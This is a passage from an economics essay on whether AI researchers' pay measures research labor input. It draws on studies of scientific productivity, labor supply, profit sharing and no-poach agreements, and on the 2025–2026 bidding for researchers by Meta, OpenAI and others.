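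The main difficulty is that a bigger budget can also improve the researchers. Someone who has learned from 100 large experiments may be better at choosing the next one, and that improvement is a real increase in labor. Pay reflects both this improvement and the effect of having more computing to direct. One could separate the two by asking how much more a lab with an unchanged budget would now pay for the same person. But such a lab would usually be outbid, and it has no reason to publish its offer.

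### Evidence from research output

Pay depends on much besides ability, so it helps to look at what researchers produce. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes data that the physicist William Shockley collected on the staff of large laboratories. In a typical case, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers. Differences this large suggest that headcount is a poor measure of research labor. But papers are an imperfect measure too, since someone who builds equipment that everyone uses may never publish.

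A count of papers also misses what researchers add to other people's work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, estimated this by studying 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared the scientists' coauthors with similar researchers whose leading coauthors were still alive. After a scientist's death, the coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals they published in, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

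The decline seems to come from losing a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues report a fall of 12.2% for coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's. The star's connections to funding committees made no clear difference. How recently a coauthor had worked with the star made no clear difference either, which suggests that the loss went beyond unfinished joint projects. They found weaker evidence that the decline was larger when the star was heavily cited.

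These results allow a rough estimate of how much of a star's influence an employer could pay for. The stars had an average of 47 coauthors, so a loss of 5% to 8% per coauthor adds up to the work of about 2.4 to 3.8 people. But only about 12% of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the star. If they lost as much as the others, the employer's share was the work of 0.3 to 0.5 people. A university that paid the star for that whole share would still have left almost nine-tenths of the effect unpaid.

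An AI company probably captures much more of the value a researcher adds to other people's work than a university does, because the researcher's closest collaborators are mostly fellow employees and the company can keep their results secret. To that extent, pay at AI companies should reflect this value better than academic pay does.

A star's contribution to a team can still differ greatly from their contribution to a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how research areas changed after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those areas, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output didn't fall and may have risen slightly.

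The newcomers' papers were also disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure and that the death let the field move in new directions. If AI research works the same way, a star's departure could hurt the company a great deal but the industry only a little. The star's pay would reflect the company's loss.

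It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. The 2019 study warns against extending them to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the research. Leading AI research has a similar structure, and an outsider with a good idea may not have the computing power to test it. AI researchers often change employers, but their moves are harder to learn from than deaths because a star who joins a rival keeps working and takes valuable knowledge along, so the rival may gain what the old team loses.

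## Scarcity, bargaining power and other reasons pay departs from contribution

In the simplest model of a competitive market, a researcher's pay rises only if they contribute more or if progress becomes worth more to employers. Actual pay also depends on how many other people could do the job, how a company divides its profits, how easily staff can leave, and what the job offers besides money.

These influences distort estimates of r mainly when they change. If a lab always pays its researchers 20% less than they contribute, its wage bill still grows at the same rate as their contribution. If competition closes that gap over three years, the wage bill grows by an extra 25%.

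### Scarcity

Training a researcher takes years, so a sudden increase in demand raises pay before it raises numbers. How extra spending divides between the two depends on the elasticity of labor supply, ε, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If spending on researchers grows by a factor G, then:

growth factor of the number of researchers = G^(ε/(1+ε))

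growth factor of pay = G^(1/(1+ε))

If ε is 3, doubling spending brings in 68% more researchers and raises pay by 19%. If ε is 0.25, it brings in only 15% more and raises pay by 74%. Dividing the wage bill by an unchanged outside wage would show labor doubling in both cases.

The best-known evidence that this happens in research comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998). The US government has funded a large part of the country's research and development, and most research spending goes on salaries. Goolsbee compared federal R&D spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. Wages rose significantly when the government spent more, particularly in occupations tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

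According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the study covered 1968 to 1994. It also found pay gains for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work. This contrast helps rule out other explanations, such as a strong economy, which would probably have raised pay in both groups.

Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of the research produced by government funding may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, about a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in research would be higher pay. The raises also reached companies with no government contracts, which could then afford less research. In AI, one lab's offers can likewise raise pay at labs that haven't made new hires.

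Other evidence suggests that supply is more flexible. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries in OECD countries and companies in France, using changes in defense budgets to isolate the effect of government money. In their summary in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, they report that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. The additional private spending reflected growth in research jobs as well as higher labor costs.

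Both findings can be true, because one industry can recruit from others and so may expand without much effect on pay, while a whole country has fewer places to recruit from. AI companies can probably hire capable programmers from elsewhere fairly easily, but people who have trained a model at the largest scale are much harder to find, because only a few companies offer that experience.

Scarcity therefore tends to make wage-based measures overstate the growth of labor during a boom. High pay also attracts students, who graduate several years later, and pay may then stagnate while the number of researchers rises, as has happened repeatedly in American engineering. Spending divided by an outside wage would then understate the growth of labor.

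Estimates of r depend on how fast pay grows, and a scarce researcher's pay can rise severalfold without any rise in contribution as progress becomes more valuable to employers. Only growth in contribution belongs in research input. The high level of scarce researchers' pay is a good reason to think they are very productive, since nobody would pay them so much otherwise, but it doesn't show that their contribution has grown as fast as their pay.

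Scarcity is less of a problem for a composition index. If experienced researchers become scarce and their pay rises relative to everyone else's, the new weights are still correct as long as companies hire experienced researchers until the last one contributes just enough to justify their pay.

### Sharing the profits

Employees of a successful company often earn more than equally good people elsewhere. Economists use the term "rent" for pay above what would be needed to keep a person in the job.

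*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) measures how much of a company's good fortune reaches its staff. It links US patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of companies and their workers. It then compares companies whose first application the patent office initially allowed with companies in the same technological area and year whose first application was initially rejected. The two groups had looked alike before the decision, so later differences probably came from the patent.

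Most patents are worth little, so the main results concern the fifth of applications with the highest predicted value. For the companies that filed them, an initial approval raised surplus (wages plus profits before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average earnings rose by about $3,700, or roughly 30 cents per extra dollar of surplus. Patents with low predicted value had no detectable effect.

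The gains were uneven. People who worked at the company when it applied for a patent gained about $7,800 a year, an 11% raise, and captured 61 cents of each dollar. The figure was still 48 cents when anyone who had ever appeared as an inventor on a patent application was excluded, so the gains were not mainly a reward for inventing. Most of the money went to company officers, men, and people already in the top half of the company's pay distribution. Starting pay for new employees did not change.

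Kline and colleagues also checked whether the companies had hired better workers. Their new recruits had earned no more in their previous jobs than recruits at companies whose applications failed. People who left after an approval kept little or none of the gain, which suggests that other employers had not learned anything new about their ability. Most likely, companies paid experienced staff more to stop them from leaving. Replacing one of them cost about as much as a new employee earns in a year.

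The median company in the study had only 17 employees, so the finding that staff receive 30 cents of each extra dollar earned may not apply to an AI company with thousands of employees. If it did, a lab with a $1 billion wage bill that earned an extra $500 million would pay its staff $150 million more, and labor measured by pay would rise by 15%.

Pay that rises with profits can bias estimates of r. If a lab's software improves, its profits may rise and its staff may get raises. An analyst who uses the wage bill to measure research input would then count those raises as additional effort and underestimate r. Timing can help identify this error, because raises that follow a breakthrough can't have caused it.

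Profit sharing can also distort a composition index. If long-serving staff receive most of the rents, the index gives them too much weight and newcomers too little. At a company where newcomers are the fastest-growing group, the index would understate the growth of labor.

### Employers' power to hold pay down

An employer has monopsony power if it can pay workers less than the value they add because they have few other places to work. For example, a lab might employ 100 researchers at $500,000 each and have to offer $510,000 to attract one more. If it has to raise everyone else's pay to match, the new researcher costs $510,000 plus $10,000 for each of the other 100, or $1.51 million. The lab will hire only someone who adds at least that much, so the new researcher will be paid at most about a third of the value they add.

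In general, workers receive ε/(1+ε) of their contribution, where ε is now the elasticity of labor supply to one employer. In the example, ε is 0.5, so workers receive a third. At a company that could recruit much more easily, with ε at 9, they would receive 90%. Monopsony power makes pay understate contribution, but the larger risk for estimates of r is that this power weakens, because pay then rises toward contribution and measured labor grows even if the research doesn't.

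Companies can gain bargaining power over employees by agreeing not to recruit from one another. In 2010, the US Justice Department reached a settlement that barred Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar from making agreements not to solicit one another's employees. Apple and Pixar had agreed in April 2007 not to cold-call each other's staff, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*. Google made similar agreements with Intuit and Intel that year and put Intel on a list in its hiring manual. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and Google said there was no evidence that its policy had affected wages.

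Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, later found that the no-poach agreements reduced salaries by an average of 5.6%. The study used salaries that employees had reported on Glassdoor to compare how pay changed at the colluding companies and elsewhere around the time of the government's investigation. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at around $28,000 per affected worker over five years and says stock bonuses also fell. Workers lost at least $3.1 billion in total, while the companies paid $435 million in damages.

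Undoing a 5.6% cut raises salaries by 5.9%, so the end of the agreements would have looked like a 5.9% increase in labor. That is small compared with the recent doubling of cost per employee at Anthropic. The most sought-after engineers may have lost more than the average, but the end of collusion on this scale could explain only a little of the rise in AI pay.

A non-compete clause, which stops an employee from joining a rival for a time after leaving, has a similar effect. California has refused to enforce these clauses since the nineteenth century, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. British courts have long enforced them if they go no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used them to stop some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, in some cases on full pay.

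Non-competes should lower British pay relative to Californian pay for the same work, because a researcher who can't start a new job for a year can't threaten to leave as credibly. Paid waiting periods, however, raise the wage bill. If 5% of a lab's researchers leave each year and the lab pays each of them for an idle year, about 5% of its research payroll goes to people who are doing no research.

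The clauses may also remove one distortion from offers to people in Britain. Much of what a recruit knows about a former employer's experiments goes out of date within a year, so these offers may depend more on the recruit's ability and less on knowledge of those secrets.

### Pay exchanged for other benefits

Researchers may accept less money for a job they like better. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) tested whether they do so for the freedom to publish. Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent jobs, most of them finishing postdocs. The main sample was 66 people who had received 166 research job offers between them.

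Stern compared salary offers made to the same scientist, since each scientist had several. Employers that allowed publishing offered about 25% less than those that didn't. Comparing salaries across different scientists showed no discount. Stern's explanation is that employers that allow publishing tend to recruit more able scientists, whose higher pay hides the discount.

Two labs could pay identical salaries, one to very able people who are free to publish and the other to less able people who are not free to publish. A pay-weighted measure would treat their staff as equal despite the difference in ability.

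Stern's estimate is uncertain, though. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the result depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern removed the academic jobs, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant.

Preferences also vary widely. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about trading pay for the freedom to publish. Some would refuse almost any amount of money to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to enter industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who thought themselves highly able wanted more money to give up publishing, and they also wanted higher pay in jobs that allowed it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, put the typical pay discount for jobs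 that allow publishing at roughly 20%.

Leading AI companies published much of their research in the 2010s and have since become far more secretive. If researchers had been accepting 25% less for the freedom to publish, a company that withdrew it would have to raise pay by a third to attract the same people. Part of the rise in AI pay may compensate researchers for losing this freedom, but such an increase could happen only once and is probably smaller than a third on average, because many researchers don't mind the secrecy.

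Researchers may also accept lower pay in exchange for access to computing. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about both salary and access to resources than students who preferred academia. This makes a trade between the two plausible but doesn't show how large it is. In Stern's full sample, jobs with cutting-edge equipment paid more, perhaps because rich employers could afford both, but this result disappeared when academic jobs were excluded. A lab that gives each researcher plenty of computing might get the same talent for less, and would have to pay more if researchers had to compete for it.

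A company's mission can raise or lower pay. People who believe in a lab's purpose may work there for less than they could earn elsewhere, while people with moral doubts may want more. If the earliest staff join out of conviction and later recruits join mainly for money, average pay will rise as the company grows, even if the later recruits are no better.

### Pay bands and equal pay

Many companies assign each employee to a grade and pay everyone in the grade within a narrow band. This saves negotiation and prevents resentment. It also suits teamwork, because it is often hard to say how much each member of a large team contributed. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact.

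Pay bands hide differences in how much individual researchers contribute. In a grade of ten researchers who each earn $1 million a year, nine might contribute $800,000 each and the tenth $2.8 million. The lab's wage bill would then accurately measure the group's total contribution. But if the tenth researcher left and the lab hired another $800,000 contributor on the same pay, the group's contribution would fall by 20% while its wage bill stayed the same.

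The opposite error occurs if better applicants join the same grade on the same pay.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold different jobs, including chief executive, chief compute officer and chief science officer, but the company's filing says they all receive equal compensation. Gerut reports that each holds 2,185,400 stock options that they could already exercise. The company says it takes "internal parity into account when determining executive compensation". Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that paying every founder the same is unusual and that pay normally becomes more closely linked to position over time.

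Identical pay doesn't show that seven people contribute the same amount, and changes in their pay are hard to interpret too. Dario and Daniela Amodei each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025. In July 2026 it more than doubled to $1.4 million, though they kept the same jobs.

The filing describes pay for founders and executives, not ordinary researchers. Dario Amodei said in a 2025 interview that Anthropic assigns each candidate a level and doesn't negotiate over it. If the company follows that rule strictly, its pay records can be used to compare levels but are almost no help in comparing people at the same level. They may also make its best researchers look less valuable than similar researchers at a company that negotiates pay individually.

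### What AI scientists earn and where they go

All these influences appear together in the most detailed study of AI researchers' earnings so far, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026). Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues linked a database of academic publications to US Census Bureau records of jobs and quarterly earnings. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who had stopped publishing. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was AI or a closely related one, such as computer vision or data science.

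The table gives yearly earnings at the top, in 2015 dollars.

| Group of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | 3.3 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | 2.2 |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | 1.3 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 | 1.0 |

The pay gap between the top 1% of AI researchers in industry and the top 1% in universities grew fivefold, from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because the growing field included more doctoral students and adjunct teachers. The average therefore fell more than a typical professor's pay did.

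Below the top of the pay scale, companies mostly increased the number of AI researchers they employed rather than how much they paid each one. The number of AI researchers in industry grew 2.4-fold, from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to 18,000 in 2011–2021, while average pay rose by about 30%. The supply of AI researchers was therefore fairly flexible over a decade. Pay rose much faster at the top, which could reflect a shortage of exceptional people, the superstar effect, or both.

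Earnings also partly reflect the stock market. The Census records count shares when they vest and options when employees exercise them, so a rising share price raises measured earnings. The records leave out unexercised options and investment gains.

The people who moved from universities to industry were mostly young. In 2021, 6.6% of university AI researchers under 40 made the move, compared with about 1% of those aged 40 or over. The rate for those under 40 had been 4.4% in 2010. After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, young researchers moved more often to companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. Moves to smaller or younger companies did not increase.

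The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37, and the median for the top tenth of earners fell from 44 to 41. An index that used age as a proxy for experience, as official US productivity statistics do, would have shown the average researcher becoming slightly less productive while top pay tripled.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people of similar age in the same field who changed jobs within academia. Three years later, the pay of those who went to industry had risen 63% relative to the comparison group. For scientists in all fields, the gain was 23%.

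A person doesn't become 63% more able by changing employer. The extra pay might reflect better computing resources, the commercial value of the work, compensation for losing academic freedom, or a share of the company's profits. The study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that equally able people can be paid very differently depending on where they work.

The 63% figure probably also includes an ordinary career step. Before moving, people who went to industry earned roughly 37% less than those who moved within academia, judging by the averages in the study's appendix. Many were presumably students or postdocs. Their relative gain would have brought their pay about level with that of the people who moved within academia.

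Their output changed even more than their pay. Relative to the comparison group, they published 65% fewer papers a year (from an average of 2.09 to about 0.7) and obtained 530% more patents (from an average of 0.06 to about 0.4). Whether their contribution appears to have risen or fallen as their pay rose therefore depends on whether it is measured by patents or papers. Neither measure covers unpublished improvements to a company's software, which estimates of r require.

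The study also found that women in industry earned 28% less than men on average in 2011–2021, compared with 17% less in universities. Pay weighting would therefore count the average woman in industry as 0.72 of the average man. These averages don't adjust for job or seniority, so they don't show how much of the gap reflects unequal pay for equal work. The gap has very little effect on measured growth, because women's share of AI researchers in industry rose only from 19% to 23%, which would lower pay-weighted labor by about 1% over two decades.

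The sample has important limits as a measure of research input at the leading AI companies. It includes AI researchers at banks, hospitals and ordinary software companies, and it leaves out engineers who have never published a paper. The records end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so they miss the period in which top pay rose fastest.

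## The bidding for top AI researchers in 2025 and what came of it

The largest known offers to individual AI researchers came in the summer of 2025, when Meta tried to rebuild its AI research by recruiting from its competitors. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April. In June it set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg began to approach researchers himself. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he visited them at home and sometimes brought homemade soup.

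If pay matches contribution, some of these offers went to people who each contribute as much as dozens of well-paid colleagues. This is an unusual chance to check whether it does, because several researchers received more than one offer within months and some of them have since left their jobs.

### What Meta offered

The best-known figure is $100 million. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of that size (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, disputed this (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest". According to Digitpatrox's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, Bosworth said that such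 offers went to very few people, all for senior leadership roles, and were not signing bonuses.

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Wired report that Bosworth described $100 million as some recruits' total compensation. Wired also reported, without naming a source, that this was the first year's pay in larger multiyear deals. So the sum was probably real for a handful of people, but it wasn't a signing bonus.

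New hires at Meta received a bonus, a salary and shares. Most of these packages depended on what happened after the person joined, unlike a signing bonus, which is cash for joining. The share awards typically depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest, and Meta could vary the payout with its share price. The published totals are therefore closer to the most a person could earn than to what Meta expected to pay.

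Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a startup, about $125 million in shares and cash over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Deitke refused. After he met with Zuckerberg, Meta offered about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, and he accepted, according to Spotmedia, citing the New York Times. Meta had probably been willing to pay far more than $125 million from the start, since the meeting may have impressed Zuckerberg but is unlikely to have doubled Deitke's expected contribution.

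Ruoming Pang ran the team that built Apple's AI models. Meta offered Pang more than $200 million over several years, on condition that Pang met certain milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. Apple did not try to match the offer.

The highest reported offer was to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, reported that Meta offered him a billion-dollar package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years with top bonuses and extraordinary share performance. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B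 offer was rejected, disputed*. Later articles often confuse the offer with the hire. Kabir, for example, describes a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, but that figure is from the offer Tulloch refused.

Most recruits got much less. Newcomer, citing two sources, reported offers ranging from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year for people with experience building generative AI models. The top of that range is still more than the median pay of chief executives of S&P companies in 2024, which The Philadelphia Inquirer puts at $17.1 million.

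The table converts the totals to yearly amounts. It also includes Wired's report of packages worth up to $300 million, which Stone said was false.

| Offer | Reported total | Length | Per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced model builders | $8 million and up | four years for the lowest | $2–20 million | reported |
| Deitke, first offer | $125 million | four years | $31 million | reported |
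| Pang | over $200 million | several years | over $50 million if four years | reported |
| Deitke, second offer | $250 million | four years | $63 million | reported |
| Highest leadership packages | $300 million | four years | $75 million | reported, Meta denies it |
| Tulloch, refused offer | up to $1.5 billion | at least six years | up to $250 million | reported, Meta denies it |
| Tulloch, accepted offer | undisclosed | undisclosed | unknown | not public |

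Meta has published none of these amounts. Bosworth's reported remark about $100 million in total pay is the closest the company has come to confirming one.

In 2016, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to recruit Tulloch from Facebook (now Meta). In an email that Jin and Hagey quote, Brockman wrote that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year there. OpenAI was offering its recruits $300,000, including the bonus. Facebook was therefore paying Tulloch 2.7 times what OpenAI would have paid him that year.

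A billion dollars over six years is $167 million a year, about 200 times what Tulloch earned in 2016. Nine years of experience, some of it at OpenAI, must have made him a better researcher, but surely not 200 times better. Much of the increase probably reflects AI companies' larger budgets, but dividing pay by an ordinary graduate's wage would count nearly all of the increase as extra labor.

### What OpenAI did to keep its staff

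OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay. In August 2025, Altman announced a one-time award for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the company. TechBriefly (2025) reports that top researchers could receive several million dollars each, and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the award quarterly over two years, in shares, cash or a mixture. In a message to staff quoted by People Matters, Altman linked the company's review of pay to "the movement in the market". The award is confirmed, but the amounts are less certain. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives $1.5 million as the highest retention bonus.

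If 100 people received $5 million each and the other 900 averaged $300,000, the award would cost $770 million over two years, or $385 million a year. That is about 6% of the $6 billion in share expense reported for OpenAI in 2025. Everyone who received the award already worked there. It may have prevented a loss of research labor, but a measure based on the wage bill would show a gain.

OpenAI also changed when new employees get their shares. Technology companies normally make new hires wait a year before any shares vest. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The article adds that Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. OpenAI said it wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares, according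 to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025).

This made an offer more valuable without changing its stated amount. Previously, a recruit with a $4 million award over four years who left after five months would have received no shares. If shares vest monthly from the start, the same recruit keeps about $417,000 worth.

Meta's campaign doesn't explain most of the rise in OpenAI's pay. OpenAI's stock-based compensation grew more than fivefold in 2024, before the campaign began, and by only about a third in 2025, though some of the cost of the 2025 bidding will appear only in later accounts. A few famous offers can attract far more attention than their share of total pay justifies.

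### Buying a team through its company

Companies made some of the largest payments for researchers through deals with other firms rather than as pay. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and took a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several colleagues moved to Meta, where Wang became head of the new superintelligence group. Meta also agreed to buy NFDG, an investment firm, before hiring its founders, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman.

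Google made a similar deal a month later. It paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license to the technology of Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with some of its researchers. Google bought no shares in Windsurf. Most of the staff stayed at Windsurf, and within days another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained of the business.

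The buyer's wage bill leaves out this money because the buyer didn't pay it to employees for their work. Meta paid cash for shares in Scale and recorded them as an investment. A license is also an asset, and the buyer spreads its cost over the years it expects to use the technology. When a company buys another outright, American accounting rules require it to include the value of the existing workforce in goodwill, the part of the price above the value of the separately identifiable assets. In each case, the new employees add to the wage bill only what they earn after they arrive.

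The exception is any part of the purchase price that depends on someone staying in the job, which the rules generally treat as pay. If a founder would lose $50 million by leaving within two years, the buyer records an extra $25 million a year in staff costs, but it records no extra staff costs if the same payment has no such condition.

Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the $14.3 billion was for people. Scale's 2024 funding round valued it at about $13.8 billion, and at that price a 49% stake would have cost $6.8 billion. The remaining $7.5 billion is about four times Anthropic's estimated wage bill for 2025. Some of that difference was for the business, because Scale had grown since 2024. But some big customers reportedly planned to leave once Meta owned nearly half of their supplier, which would have made the stake worth less.

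Adding such payments to the wage bill in the year of the deal would make research labor appear to jump and then fall sharply, so it is better to spread them over several years. If the whole Windsurf payment had been for people who stayed four years, it would add $600 million a year. For measuring growth, though, it is simpler to count the people who moved and give them the same weight as others in their grade.

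### What a bid pays for

Suppose a researcher is worth $60 million a year to Meta, $40 million to OpenAI and $30 million to Google. In open bidding, Google drops out at $30 million and OpenAI at $40 million, so Meta pays just over $40 million. The price shows what the researcher is worth to OpenAI, but only the minimum the researcher is worth to Meta.

Without Meta, OpenAI would have paid just over $30 million. Meta's arrival therefore raised the researcher's pay by a third, though nobody's opinion of the researcher had changed. Bosworth described a very similar situation, saying that Altman was countering Meta's offers and so "creating a small market" for very few people.

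Researchers also care who employs them. According to Jin and Hagey, Meta had approached more than 100 OpenAI employees by August 2025 and hired at least 10. Those who refused believed that OpenAI was closest to building AI as capable as people, preferred a smaller company, or didn't want their work to serve a product that depended on advertising. Meta also approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines, and at first none of them left. It had hired at least two people from Anthropic, both former Meta employees. If a researcher would accept $20 million from OpenAI but wants $40 million from Meta, the extra $20 million is compensation for working at Meta instead of OpenAI.

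A lab may also bid more to keep a researcher away from a competitor. The Independent noted that even if the right hire costs more than a billion dollars, at least no one else in the industry can hire that person. Two labs might each expect to gain $30 million from a researcher's work and to lose $20 million of business if the other lab made the hire. Each would then bid up to $50 million, and the researcher would earn $50 million for work worth $30 million to the lab.

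A well-known hire may attract others. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025, more than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed her. If a leader's presence persuades five people to join for $2 million a year less each than they would otherwise accept, the leader is worth an extra $10 million a year to the employer. Most of the people who follow a leader would have done AI research anyway.

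A lab may also be paying for a small chance of a very large gain. A researcher with a 1% chance each year of producing an idea worth $5 billion is worth $50 million a year. That researcher would produce no such idea in 99 years out of 100, so one disappointing hire doesn't show that the lab overpaid. The idea is worth less to the field than to the lab if someone else would have found it a few months later.

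Finally, the new employer often has to replace the unvested shares that a recruit gives up by leaving. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* lists this among the things Meta paid for. If a $4 million award grows tenfold in value before any of it vests, a rival must offer $40 million to match it, and the researcher's recorded pay for the same work rises tenfold with the move.

The next table splits a hypothetical bid of $60 million a year into parts. One column shows whether each part belongs in a measure of the whole field's research input, and another shows whether the move adds to that input.

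| Part of the bid | Amount | Part of the field's research input? | Does the move add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the person would do at any lab | $15 million | yes | no |
| Extra research made possible by the new lab | $5 million | yes | yes |
| Chance of a major discovery | $10 million | yes, if others wouldn't soon make it | only if the new lab makes it likelier |
| Keeping the person from a rival | $10 million | no | no |
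| Knowledge of a rival's methods | $8 million | no | slightly, by avoiding repeated experiments |
| Attracting other researchers | $5 million | no | only if they come from outside the field |
| Replacing unvested shares | $7 million | no | no |

In this example, the person's research is worth at most $30 million, half the bid, and the move adds around $5 million. The proportions could be quite different in practice, but Meta mainly recruited people who were already doing AI research at places such as OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic, so most of their work moved from one company to another. Deitke may be an exception, because someone from a small startup could probably run much larger experiments at Meta.

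### The winner's curse

Even a company that cares only about research can pay too much. Bidders have to guess how much a researcher will contribute, and the one that guesses highest usually wins, so the winner is likely to have guessed too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. The idea comes from Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three petroleum engineers who used it in 1971 to explain why companies had earned so little from oil leases won at auction.

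Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to any lab. The labs' estimates of that value are normally distributed around $50 million with a standard deviation of $15 million, and each lab keeps bidding until the price reaches its estimate. The winner then pays the second-highest estimate. With three labs, that is the middle estimate, which averages $50 million, so the winner doesn't overpay on average. With five labs the average price is $57 million, and with ten it is $65 million.

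Careful bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the person is worth, especially when there are many competitors. Oil companies can learn to do this over hundreds of auctions, but AI companies had little experience with offers of this size.

The current employer usually knows more about a researcher than its rivals do. If it lets someone go without a counter-offer, the winning bidder has some reason to worry that it overpaid. Apple's decision not to match Meta's offer to Pang could be a warning of this kind. But Apple may have had less use for Pang's skills, and matching the offer would have meant paying far above its normal scale. OpenAI later pursued Pang for months, which suggests that it also rated Pang highly.

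A constant rate of overpayment wouldn't distort measured growth, but in 2025 Meta became a much more aggressive bidder. In the example, going from three bidders to five raises pay by 15% with no change in anyone's ability.

### Who stayed, who left and what Meta built

Pang left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026, after about seven months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026) describes a wave of departures from Meta's AI team around that time. If Pang's $200 million had vested evenly over four years, he would have earned $29 million in seven months. The actual amount could have been lower because of the milestones or higher because of a large signing bonus, but the headline $200 million was probably several times what Meta paid him.

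Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta after about 11 months there. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant and that his reason for leaving was unclear. He did not tell colleagues where he was going next, and Meta declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

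About two weeks earlier, Meta had hired another Thinking Machines co-founder, Luke Metz. Metz had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines earlier in the year, as Fried (2026) notes in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, so Meta was Metz's third employer of 2026. Each such move can bring a new signing bonus and share award without adding a researcher to the industry.

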